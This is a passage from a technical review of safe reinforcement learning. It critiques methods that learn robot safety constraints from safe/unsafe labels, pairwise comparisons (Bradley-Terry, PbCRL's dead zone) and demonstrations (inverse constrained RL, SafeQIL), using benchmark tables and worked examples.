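Tests with simulated feedback suggest that the required rate gives designers only rough control over the true cost. Lowering the rate from 0.99 to 0.8 makes the budget 22 times larger, but the average true cost hardly changed on the Ant task (20.4 and 20.5), while on Hopper it rose from 18.0 to 26.7. At a required rate of 0.5, all four tasks ended above the limit of 25. The benchmark tables list average true costs, not the share of acceptable episodes, so they don't show whether a required rate of 0.9 makes nine in ten episodes acceptable.

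The method also gives the robot little reason to limit the damage once a run has failed. In the runs that Low and colleagues plotted, the learned cost tends to peak around the step where the true total cost passes 25. Once the estimated probability of the run being safe nears zero, further unsafe steps can add little to the learned cost, so it indicates when the run failed but not how much harm was done.

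#### Wrong labels

Low and colleagues simulated unreliable raters by flipping each checkpoint label with a fixed probability. The table shows average true costs for 1,000 labelled runs and a limit of 25.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
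| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They conclude that the method withstands moderate noise. That holds for three of the tasks with up to 10 per cent of labels wrong, but the Hopper agent exceeded the cost limit at 5 per cent. Its costs varied so much between seeds that the excess could be due to chance. In some cases, staying safe also meant a lower return. On AntRun, the return fell from 494 without noise to 364 with 10 per cent wrong labels. Random flips are a fairly mild test because they partly cancel out over many labels, unlike the errors of a person who consistently misjudges one kind of situation.

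### Spreading the cost of a stop

RLSF and TraCeS collect new labels while the robot trains. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from existing recordings when nobody can provide more labels. Each unsafe recording ends at its first unsafe step, where a supervisor or an automatic monitor stopped the run. In the stop model of Poletti and colleagues, the supervisor instead steps in before any harm occurs.

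The simplest approach gives the last step of a stopped run a cost of 1 and every other step 0. This assigns all the cost to the final step, when a collision may already have been unavoidable. Gelo and colleagues instead train a recurrent network to predict, after each step, whether the run will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction, and the last step's cost also includes any remaining difference between the final prediction and the actual label. The following table illustrates this for two short runs.

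| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped run: prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Stopped run: cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Near miss: prediction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Near miss: cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

In the stopped run, most of the cost falls on steps 4 and 5, so the step before the violation is assigned as much cost as the violation itself. In the near miss, the steps that bring the robot out of danger have negative costs, which cancel the cost of entering danger. TraCeS cannot represent a recovery because its factors never exceed 1.

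The final correction makes each run's costs add up to its original label. From this, Gelo and colleagues prove that the original and the redistributed costs permit the same policies and have the same best policy, however poor the network's predictions are. Redistributing the costs gives the training algorithm a signal at many steps instead of one. But the proof relies on undiscounted sums, while their training algorithm discounts future costs. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a cost of 1 counts as 0.37 at step 100 and as 0.61 at step 50, so moving costs to earlier steps changes the problem somewhat.

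Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where coming too close to another vehicle was unsafe, and on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region. A script placed the stops in 5,000 recorded episodes per task. They reported that the method reduced violations roughly fivefold on both tasks. It led to fewer violations than training on the original stop labels or using a classifier that, much like RLSF, predicted whether a step belonged to an unsafe run.

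On the highway, the agent's return did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained on reward alone ($p = 0.35$), but with only five seeds, the test could miss a sizeable loss. For each method, the researchers tried several cost budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so the figures describe a well-tuned system. Shifting the stops by up to 15 steps, or flipping 20 per cent of the labels, raised violations less for this method than for the other two.

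The network learns which situations tend to precede a stop but not which actions cause it. If the recorded cars usually changed lanes shortly before a collision, the network assigns a cost to changing lanes, even when the real mistake was braking too late. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Guarantees from labels on single steps

Labels on single steps avoid the credit-assignment problem, and earlier work used them to prove much stronger results. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents an algorithm that never takes an unsafe action, even during training. It starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards every rule that contradicts a label. The agent may use only policies that are safe under every remaining rule.

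The running example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs. Suppose every candidate rule classifies driving forward as safe beyond some distance from the stairs, and the rules differ only in that distance. The labels so far show that driving forward is safe at 50 centimetres and unsafe at 10. Between those distances the rules conflict, so the robot may not drive forward there. It can still stop at 40 centimetres, record what it sees and ask after the episode whether driving forward would have been safe. The algorithm rewards the robot for reaching states where the rules conflict, and moves on to the actual task only when few such states remain.

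This method needs few labels. Halving the permitted shortfall in reward at least doubles the theoretical number of episodes, but adds only a roughly fixed number of labels. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The true safety rule is among the candidates.
- The designer knows one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.
- Every label is correct.

A single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. Xie and colleagues' correction method has the same weakness. In a small test with five-step episodes, four possible actions and error-free simulated labels, the agent took no unsafe actions and reached a near-optimal return. It needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered.

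A policy that is always safe may not exist. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a racing driver travelling at 100 kilometres per hour has no safe action one metre from a wall. Their algorithm therefore looks ahead to the end of the episode and aims to keep every remaining step safe with high probability. Because the probabilities multiply, a 99 per cent chance of 50 safe steps requires each step to be safe with a probability of about 99.98 per cent.

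Wachi and colleagues assume that the probability of a "safe" label depends on a safety score, a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Before each action, their algorithm estimates the current score cautiously and subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode. It allows the action only if enough remains. To limit the possible fall, they assume that similar states have similar features. They also assume a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, under which the state changes only a little at each step. Unlike Bennett and colleagues, they allow for random errors in the labels.

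They tested the algorithm on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated labels and 50 moves per episode. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76 per cent of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only the current step earned 86 per cent but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The researchers generated the safety labels with the kind of formula the algorithm assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when that formula is wrong. In a long enough episode, no action would qualify, because the amount subtracted grows with the number of remaining steps but the score has a fixed maximum.

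### Guaranteeing the data instead of the policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, offer a weaker guarantee that also needs far weaker assumptions. They score each run in a fixed collection of recorded runs for safety, using a model fitted to comparisons of short clips, and train a policy to copy the runs that score above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they draw 200 runs at random and ask only whether each exceeded its cost limit.

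A statistical test then checks whether at most 25 per cent of the kept runs are unsafe. The strictest cut-off keeps the top 15 per cent, so about 30 of the 200 labelled runs should fall above it. If exactly 30 do, the test passes if no more than four of them are unsafe. If the strictest cut-off fails, the method issues no certificate. The probability of certifying a collection that breaks the 25 per cent limit is at most 10 per cent, even if the scoring model is inaccurate. That probability is calculated over all attempts, including those that end without a certificate, so where certificates are rare, more than 10 per cent of those issued could be wrong.

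The certificate applies to the training data, not to the robot. On 15 benchmark tasks with simulated labels, the method issued certificates for four. The resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on all four of those tasks and on eight of the other 11, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a policy is unsafe.

Haroon and Fleming's comparisons also suggest that credit assignment isn't always necessary. Policies that copied runs selected by a classifier trained only on the 200 whole-run labels were safe on 11 of the 15 tasks. When they used the true cost to select the data, copying whole safe runs gave safe policies on 12 tasks, but copying safe segments did so on only two. They attribute this difference to segments breaking up the sequence of actions needed to avoid a hazard. These results apply to policies that copy recorded behaviour, but a robot that learns by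 trial and error under a constraint still needs a cost for the steps it takes.

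## Learning a constraint from comparisons

A rater who compares two unsafe runs can say which was worse. Comparisons therefore give some information about severity that safe/unsafe labels lack, though they don't show how much worse one run was than the other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The cost model gives every step a cost, and the cost $C$ of a run is the sum over its steps. The probability that a rater judges run A to be safer than run B is then

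$$P(A \text{ safer than } B) = \frac{e^{C(B)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}} = \sigma\big(C(B)-C(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If A has a cost of 1 and B has a cost of 3, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If the costs are equal, the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the costs to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Long runs cause less trouble here than they did for Chirra and colleagues, whose product of 1,000 probabilities shrank towards zero. Step costs can be positive or negative, so their sum over a long run doesn't have to be large.

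The formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so costs of 101 and 103 fit a comparison as well as costs of 1 and 3. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show which runs are acceptable under a constraint.

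#### Adding a threshold

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, solved this for a chatbot by asking people for two things: which of two answers was more harmful, and whether each answer was safe. They treated the second judgment as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fixed the cost of that answer at zero. Li and colleagues use the same device for robots. Their imaginary run has a true cost equal to the hidden limit and a learned cost of zero, so

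$$P(\text{run is safe}) = \sigma(-C).$$

A run with a learned cost of −2 is safe with probability 0.88, and one with a cost of 2 is safe with probability 0.12. The threshold for the learned cost is zero, whatever the hidden limit was.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparisons can outweigh these labels, since five answers have five labels but form ten pairs. In their example, one safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters consistently judge a second safe answer to be slightly worse. With twice as many comparisons as labels, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1, which wrongly marks it as unsafe.

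However, the example counts each label only once. In the loss Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so comparisons never outnumber labels. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the best-fitting cost in the same example is −0.45, which is in the safe range. The objection would apply to a system that counted each label once, and the resulting error would make it too cautious.

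### Why a correct ranking can give the wrong average

Li and colleagues consider the opposite error, a learned constraint that is too loose. As an earlier example showed, a model can rank every run correctly and still underestimate the average cost. The table below compares such a model (Model 1) with an accurate one (Model 2) on six runs of one policy, with a hidden limit of 20.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Average |
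|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 95 | 25 |
| Label | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | |
| Model 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.42 |
| Model 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Both models rank the runs correctly and put each one on the correct side of zero. Model 2 outputs the true cost minus 20, divided by 10. Its average is above zero, so training would continue to make the policy safer. Model 1's average is below zero, so the policy would already count as meeting the constraint, although its true average cost is 5 above the limit.

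The training loss is slightly lower for Model 2, because it falls when correct predictions become more confident, but it would be lower still if run 6 had a cost of 75. An "unsafe" label raises a run's cost at a rate of $1-\sigma(C)$, which falls from 0.12 at a cost of 2 to 0.0006 at a cost of 7.5. The final cost of the worst run therefore depends largely on the network and on when training stops, and only loosely on how bad the run was.

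In principle, raters' mistakes could show how much two runs differ in cost. If people behaved exactly as the formula assumes, they would pick the wrong run 27 per cent of the time at a cost difference of 1 and 12 per cent of the time at a difference of 2. At a difference of 7, they would make one mistake in about 1,100 comparisons, which is too rare to measure. The cost of an extreme run would therefore be hard to estimate unless there were other runs with costs in between. A script that always picks the run with the lower true cost makes no mistakes, so its simulated feedback shows only the order of the runs.

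*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models. No method that uses only rankings can always find the model people like best overall, because rankings don't show how much a loss on one prompt matters compared with a gain on another. An average cost also requires weighing many mild runs against one terrible one.

#### The long upper tail

The error matters most when a few runs have very large costs, which Li and colleagues expect because one collision often leads to more. A true cost also cannot fall below zero, but it can rise far above the limit. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes this imbalance during training. Early on, the cost that only a small share of runs exceeds can be several times the limit. When it later falls below the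 limit, the gap can be no larger than the limit itself.

According to Li and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, and so underestimates the average cost. They support this with a plot of 5,000 sampled runs of the Goal task, but don't prove that it must happen. The true costs had a long upper tail and an average above the limit, while the Bradley-Terry costs were fairly symmetric and had an average below it.

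The trained agents' costs fit this account. On Goal, the agent that used the plain Bradley-Terry model had an average learned cost of 0.12, just above the threshold of zero, but its true cost was 27 against a limit of 20. On Button, its learned cost was −0.51, well within the constraint, but its true cost again exceeded the limit.

Poor classification does not explain the difference. The plain model correctly classified 85 per cent of Goal runs as safe or unsafe, against 87 per cent for the improved model that Li and colleagues propose. On Button, the plain model scored 82 per cent and the improved one 80. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either model.

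### The dead zone

The improved method is called Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, or PbCRL. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons and changes the loss for labels. A safe run should still have a cost below zero, but an unsafe run should now have a cost above some positive number $\delta$. The interval between zero and $\delta$ is the dead zone. With $\epsilon = 1$ for a safe run and $\epsilon = 0$ for an unsafe one, each run adds

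$$-\,\epsilon\,\log\sigma(-C)\;-\;(1-\epsilon)\,\log\sigma(C-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta$ to zero gives the plain loss. The table shows how strongly an "unsafe" label pushes a run's cost up under each loss.

| Current learned cost of the unsafe run | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push without a dead zone | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Push with $\delta = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.018 |

The push is stronger everywhere, but it is the same for all unsafe runs with the same learned cost. A run with 21 unsafe steps and a run with 400 are both labeled "unsafe", and the dead zone raises the learned cost of both, so only the comparisons distinguish them.

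#### What the proofs establish

Li and colleagues prove their result in three steps:

- At any given cost, the dead-zone loss pushes an unsafe run's cost up more strongly than the plain loss does.
- If the cost starts at the same value under both losses and training uses the same step size, it is therefore higher under the dead-zone loss after any number of steps.
- Because this holds for every unsafe run, the share of runs above any given positive cost is larger too.

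They describe the outcome as a heavier upper tail. In statistics, a heavy tail usually means that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger. The proof establishes a weaker property, which adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe run would also produce. If the updates in the proof continue for long enough, the gap between the two costs approaches exactly $\delta$.

In the six-run example, adding 1 to both unsafe runs in Model 1 raises the average from −0.42 to −0.08, which is still too low to reveal the violation. Adding 2 instead raises it to 0.25, and the policy correctly fails. The proof holds for any positive $\delta$, so it cannot show that the new tail matches the true one. A large enough $\delta$ would make a safe policy fail too.

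The proof also treats each run's cost as a separate number and considers only the loss for labels. In the actual system, one neural network computes all the costs, so raising the cost of an unsafe run can also raise the cost of a safe run that passes through similar states. The comparisons and another term in the loss also affect the costs.

### Spreading the costs apart

That further term rewards the model for giving different runs different costs:

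$$-\,\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{H}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of runs, $\zeta$ is a small weight, and $H$ is the entropy of the comparison labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Li and colleagues call the ratio a signal-to-noise ratio, with $H$ as the noise. But if the two runs in each pair appear in random order, the first is safer about half the time, so $H$ is about 0.69 whether the rater judges carefully or guesses. Because $H$ then stays nearly constant, the term mainly rewards variance in practice.

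Raising the variance of the learned costs is meant to help the policy learn. If all runs had nearly the same learned cost, the agent would get little indication of which actions were safer. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of the costs limits how strongly they can influence each policy update. Raising the variance raises that limit, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger or more accurate influence. For example, doubling every cost would quadruple the variance without adding any information about safety.

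They tested the variance term on Goal, where the cost limit was 20. Halfway through training, the agent's true cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with $\zeta = 0.001$. By the end, both agents had a cost of about 18, but the agent with the term had a higher return (23.4 against 20.7). The term therefore seems to speed up training and raise the return, without making the final policy safer.

The weight has to be chosen carefully. With $\zeta = 0.01$, the final return dropped to 6.5 and the cost rose to 21.9, probably because the term lets a model that already ranks its runs correctly keep lowering its loss by spreading the costs further apart.

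### Adjusting the dead zone during training

The best $\delta$ for the first set of recordings may not suit the runs that the agent produces later. Li and colleagues therefore keep $\delta$ fixed while they fit the first cost model, and adjust it once the agent starts training. At intervals, the rater labels a small batch of new runs. The method compares the share of runs that the rater called unsafe with the share that have a learned cost above zero, and changes $\delta$ to bring the two closer. If the rater calls six of 20 runs unsafe but only four have a learned cost above zero, the model is underestimating the risk, so the method increases $\delta$.

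This adjustment corrects the number of violations but not their size. In the six-run example, Model 1 puts two runs above zero, and the rater rejects the same two. Because the shares match, the method would leave $\delta$ unchanged even though the model's average is wrong. The adjustment detects when a model misclassifies runs near the limit, but it can miss a tail that is too short.

### How close the learned costs come to the true ones

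To test the explanation directly, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. To compute it for two equally large sets of costs, one sorts both sets, pairs them in order, averages the squared differences and takes the square root. If every cost is off by 10, the distance is 10. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the measure is sensitive to the tail. In the six-run example, Model 1 puts run 6 at 40 on the scale of true costs instead of 95, and this one error produces a distance of 22.5.

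| Task | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.8 | 42.7 | 68.1 |
| Push | 20.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Button | 44.3 | 78.8 | 165.5 |

PbCRL came closest to the true distribution on all three tasks. Within each task, agents also ended with a true cost nearer the limit when the distance to the true distribution was smaller. A script generated all the comparisons and labels from the true cost.

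The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures come from labels on whole runs, whereas Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels for Goal and Push. The large distance is due to costs that are much too high, while the plain Bradley-Terry costs are too low on average.

The distances also depend on how one converts learned costs, which have an arbitrary unit, to the scale of true costs. Li and colleagues say they normalised the costs for their plot but don't give the rule. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps.

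The source of PbCRL's data is another reason for caution. Each method could use 20,000 queries, and PbCRL used 18,000 of them before its agent began training. Those queries were about runs from an agent trained with the Lagrangian version of PPO, which learns from the true cost in these experiments. Someone who needs to learn a constraint because nobody can write it down would have no such agent, and runs from a less suitable one might include few near the limit.

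#### Changing the size of the dead zone

The clearest evidence for the dead zone comes from varying only $\delta$. The limits on true cost were 20 for Goal and 35 for Push.

| | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: distance | 38.9 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 29.1 |
| Goal: agent's true cost | 28.1 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Push: distance | 36.1 | 35.8 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
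| Push: agent's true cost | 42.5 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 30.9 |

With $\delta = 0$, the distance on Goal is close to the plain model's 42.7, so the dead zone accounts for most of the improvement. The distance is smallest at $\delta = 1$ and grows again at $\delta = 2$, where the dead zone overcorrects. The accuracy of the safe/unsafe classification on Goal rises slightly as $\delta$ increases, from 84 to 88 per cent, so it doesn't show which setting gives the best distribution.

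These results show that $\delta$ matters, but not how to choose it. Li and colleagues prefer $\delta = 1$ because it gives the smallest distance and an agent close to the limit, but measuring either one requires the true cost, which a designer with only labels would not have. If safety is the main concern, $\delta = 2$ may be the better choice, since it kept the cost further below the limit on both tasks and reduced the return by only about 4 per cent on Goal and 8 per cent on Push.

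#### Lowering the threshold instead

A simpler remedy would be to keep the plain model and aim for a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal with targets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The agent's true cost fell, but they found a worse balance between cost and return than with PbCRL. They add that a designer often cannot lower the limit because it is only implicit in the raters' labels.

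That second argument is weaker than the first. A designer could still lower the learned threshold from zero to, say, −0.5, and would have to find the right amount by trial and error, much as with $\delta$. The dead zone does have the advantage that its correction shrinks as the policy becomes safer. Lowering the threshold tightens the constraint equally for every policy, but the dead zone raises only the costs of unsafe runs. If a third of the runs are unsafe, raising their costs by 1 adds 0.33 to the average cost, and if one in 20 is unsafe, it adds only 0.05.

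#### Wrong comparisons and a different task

Li and colleagues also measured the distances with wrong preference labels, on Goal and on a driving task in which a car has to get past a blocked road.

| Wrong labels | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: plain | Blocked road: PbCRL | Blocked road: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
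| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL keeps its advantage up to 10 per cent but has lost it at 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, its distance has already more than doubled and is nearly as large as it is with correct labels and no dead zone.

On the blocked road, the two methods are equally close to the true costs even when every label is correct. Yet the agent trained with the plain model exceeded the limit, and the PbCRL agent did not. The distance between distributions therefore cannot fully explain why PbCRL agents are safer. The average learned cost can be slightly too low without changing the distance much, and because the limit on this task is only 0.1, a small error can lead the agent to exceed it. The variance term or the adjustment during training may also have made the difference.

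## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A person who can't describe a safety rule may still be able to follow it. If someone steers a robot to its goal by a long route when a shorter one exists, the detour suggests that something on the shorter route is off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning estimates constraints from detours like this. The demonstrator doesn't have to label anything or produce an unsafe run.

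The method has to know the reward, because the learner can only recognise a detour if it knows what the demonstrator wants. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes there are no constraints and estimates the reward. If the assumed reward is wrong, the learner can mistake a preference for a constraint. For example, if it assumes that a driver only wants to arrive quickly, it could infer that motorways are banned when the driver takes the coast road for the view.

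### A small example

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the demonstrator with a simulated agent that knows the reward but not the constraint. This agent favours good routes without always taking the best one. The probability of a route is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

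1. Calculate how often the agent would enter each place.
2. Among the places that no demonstration enters, ban the one that the agent enters most often.
3. Recalculate the agent's behaviour under the ban, and stop once a further ban would hardly improve the match with the demonstrations.

Suppose an agent has to cross a three-by-three grid from the bottom left cell to the bottom right. It can't move diagonally, and it loses one point for every move. The direct route through the bottom middle cell takes two moves, but the demonstrator always goes up, right, right and down, which takes four. The table shows how often the agent would enter each cell that the demonstrator avoids, counting only routes that never enter a cell twice.

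| Cell | Before any ban | After a ban on the bottom middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle | 87% | 0% |
| Top middle | 6% | 29% |
| Top left | 4% | 19% |
| Top right | 4% | 19% |

The algorithm first bans the bottom middle cell. This raises the agent's probability of taking the demonstrator's route from 9 per cent to 71 per cent. Banning the top middle cell would raise it to 100 per cent.

Adding one ban at a time doesn't always give the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting set rules out at least 63 per cent as much of the agent's probability as the best set of the same size.

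### Forbidden or merely unhelpful

The ban on the top middle cell may well be a mistake. The route through the top row is longer, so an efficient demonstrator would avoid it even if it were safe, and repeating the demonstration would not show whether the cell is safe. If nothing limits the number of bans, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything the demonstrations don't contain.

Whether the algorithm adds this ban depends on how careless it assumes the demonstrator is. If the penalty for each move is three points instead of one, the agent enters the top middle cell in only 0.7 per cent of runs after the first ban, so the cell's absence from the demonstrations is only weak evidence that it is banned. In their experiments, Scobee and Sastry stopped when another ban would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, by 0.1 or less.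 This ban reduces it by 0.34 when the penalty is one point and by 0.007 when it is three.

The algorithm can also miss a real constraint. On a larger grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it failed to find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban. Missing the ban causes harm only if an agent is later given a task for which the move is useful.

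Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and banned three others by mistake. The algorithm requires every demonstration to be free of violations, because it can never ban a square that even one volunteer has entered.

### Constraints for continuous robots

For robots with continuous sensor readings, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a neural network $\zeta$ that gives each state and action a value near 1 if the constraint permits it and near 0 if not. The value of a run $\tau$ is the product over its steps. The network changes in the direction

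$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are $N$ demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are $M$ runs of the current agent. This raises the values of what the demonstrator does and lowers the values of what the agent does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. The agent then trains again with a cost of $1-\zeta$ per step, and the cycle repeats. An extra term pulls all values towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

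In one experiment, the Ant robot had to stay out of the region more than three units behind its starting point. Both the new method and a variant of GAIL, a standard imitation method, matched the simulated agent that provided the demonstrations. The researchers then gave the learned constraints to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a Point robot with a different task. Agents with the new method's constraint again matched the demonstrator. Agents with the GAIL constraint never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, which suggests that the GAIL constraint forbade too much, even though it had worked on the original task. For the Point robot, the researchers also let the network see only the position, which ruled out many wrong explanations in advance.

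Demonstrations of different trips are more informative than repetitions of the same trip. In the grid example, a demonstrator going from the top left cell to the top right would pass through the top middle cell if it were safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) learns one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called VICRL, which instead estimates how probable each candidate constraint is.

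### Allowing only what demonstrations prove safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that allows only mixtures of behaviours that demonstrators have shown. The method doesn't require knowing what reward each demonstrator was pursuing.

Suppose one safe driver averages 8 seconds per trip above the speed limit and 2 seconds too close to the car ahead, while another averages 2 and 6 seconds. A policy that copies each driver on half its trips averages 5 and 4 seconds. If the cost is a weighted sum of these two times, the policy's average cost is halfway between the drivers' costs, so it meets any threshold that both drivers meet. The safe set contains mixtures of the two drivers in any proportion. It excludes a driver who averages only 1 second of each, because the method doesn't assume that less time speeding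 or following too closely is safer.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the set cannot safely be any larger. For every policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but makes that policy unsafe. The guarantee assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. It also covers only the average cost, not the cost of each trip.

The safe set may be too small to contain a good policy. If the full set of safe policies has 100 corners, the theoretical bound requires about 6,900 demonstrators, each optimal for their own goal, for 90 per cent confidence that the set includes the best safe policy. In practice, far fewer may be enough. At a simulated four-way intersection, about 200 computer-generated demonstrations led to high returns. The car also stayed safe when it had learned from left and right turns but had to drive straight on, and when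 aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones. This was partly because the car stopped before the intersection, and earned no reward, whenever training found no policy inside the safe set.

### SafeQIL and 40 human demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected demonstrations from a person who steered the robots with a keyboard. They recorded 40 runs for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with no violations.

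SafeQIL evaluates each state separately because, when values are multiplied over a whole run, a single unfamiliar step can make the entire run look unsafe. It never produces an explicit constraint. Instead, a classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states and from a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability in unfamiliar ones. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of −0.7, and 0.01 gives −4.6, so the agent gains by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the action in a matched demonstrated state.

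The table shows average return followed by true cost, over three seeds. "ICRL" is the 2020 method with the neural network $\zeta$. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran it with two groups of settings. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward, and SAC is the algorithm SafeQIL builds on, run without any constraint.

| Method | Goal (Point) | Circle (Point) | Button (Car) | Push (Car) |
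|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
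| SAC | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

Compared with SAC, SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 per cent on Goal and by more than 90 per cent on Circle. But its cost exceeded the usual benchmark limit of 25 on every task, while the human demonstrator incurred none. On Circle, VICRL was much safer than SafeQIL and achieved almost the same return.

On Button and Push, SafeQIL's returns were negative, so its cost may have been lower partly because the robots weren't doing the task. Even without a constraint, SAC's return on Push was only 1.5, compared with the person's 7.5. The Button result is also very uncertain, because the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost between seeds (73.0) was larger than its average cost.

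On Goal, the constraints inferred by VICRL and by ICRL with its own settings probably had little effect. Both methods seem less safe than an agent with no constraint, but they build on PPO, which itself had costs of 57 to 61 without a constraint.

The researchers tuned each method for the best trade-off between return and true cost. Someone who had only demonstrations couldn't do this, so the results are probably optimistic.

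Removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost on Goal to 45.0, which showed that the penalty matters. Removing the limit on action values lowered the cost to 29.0, but that difference is well within the variation between seeds.

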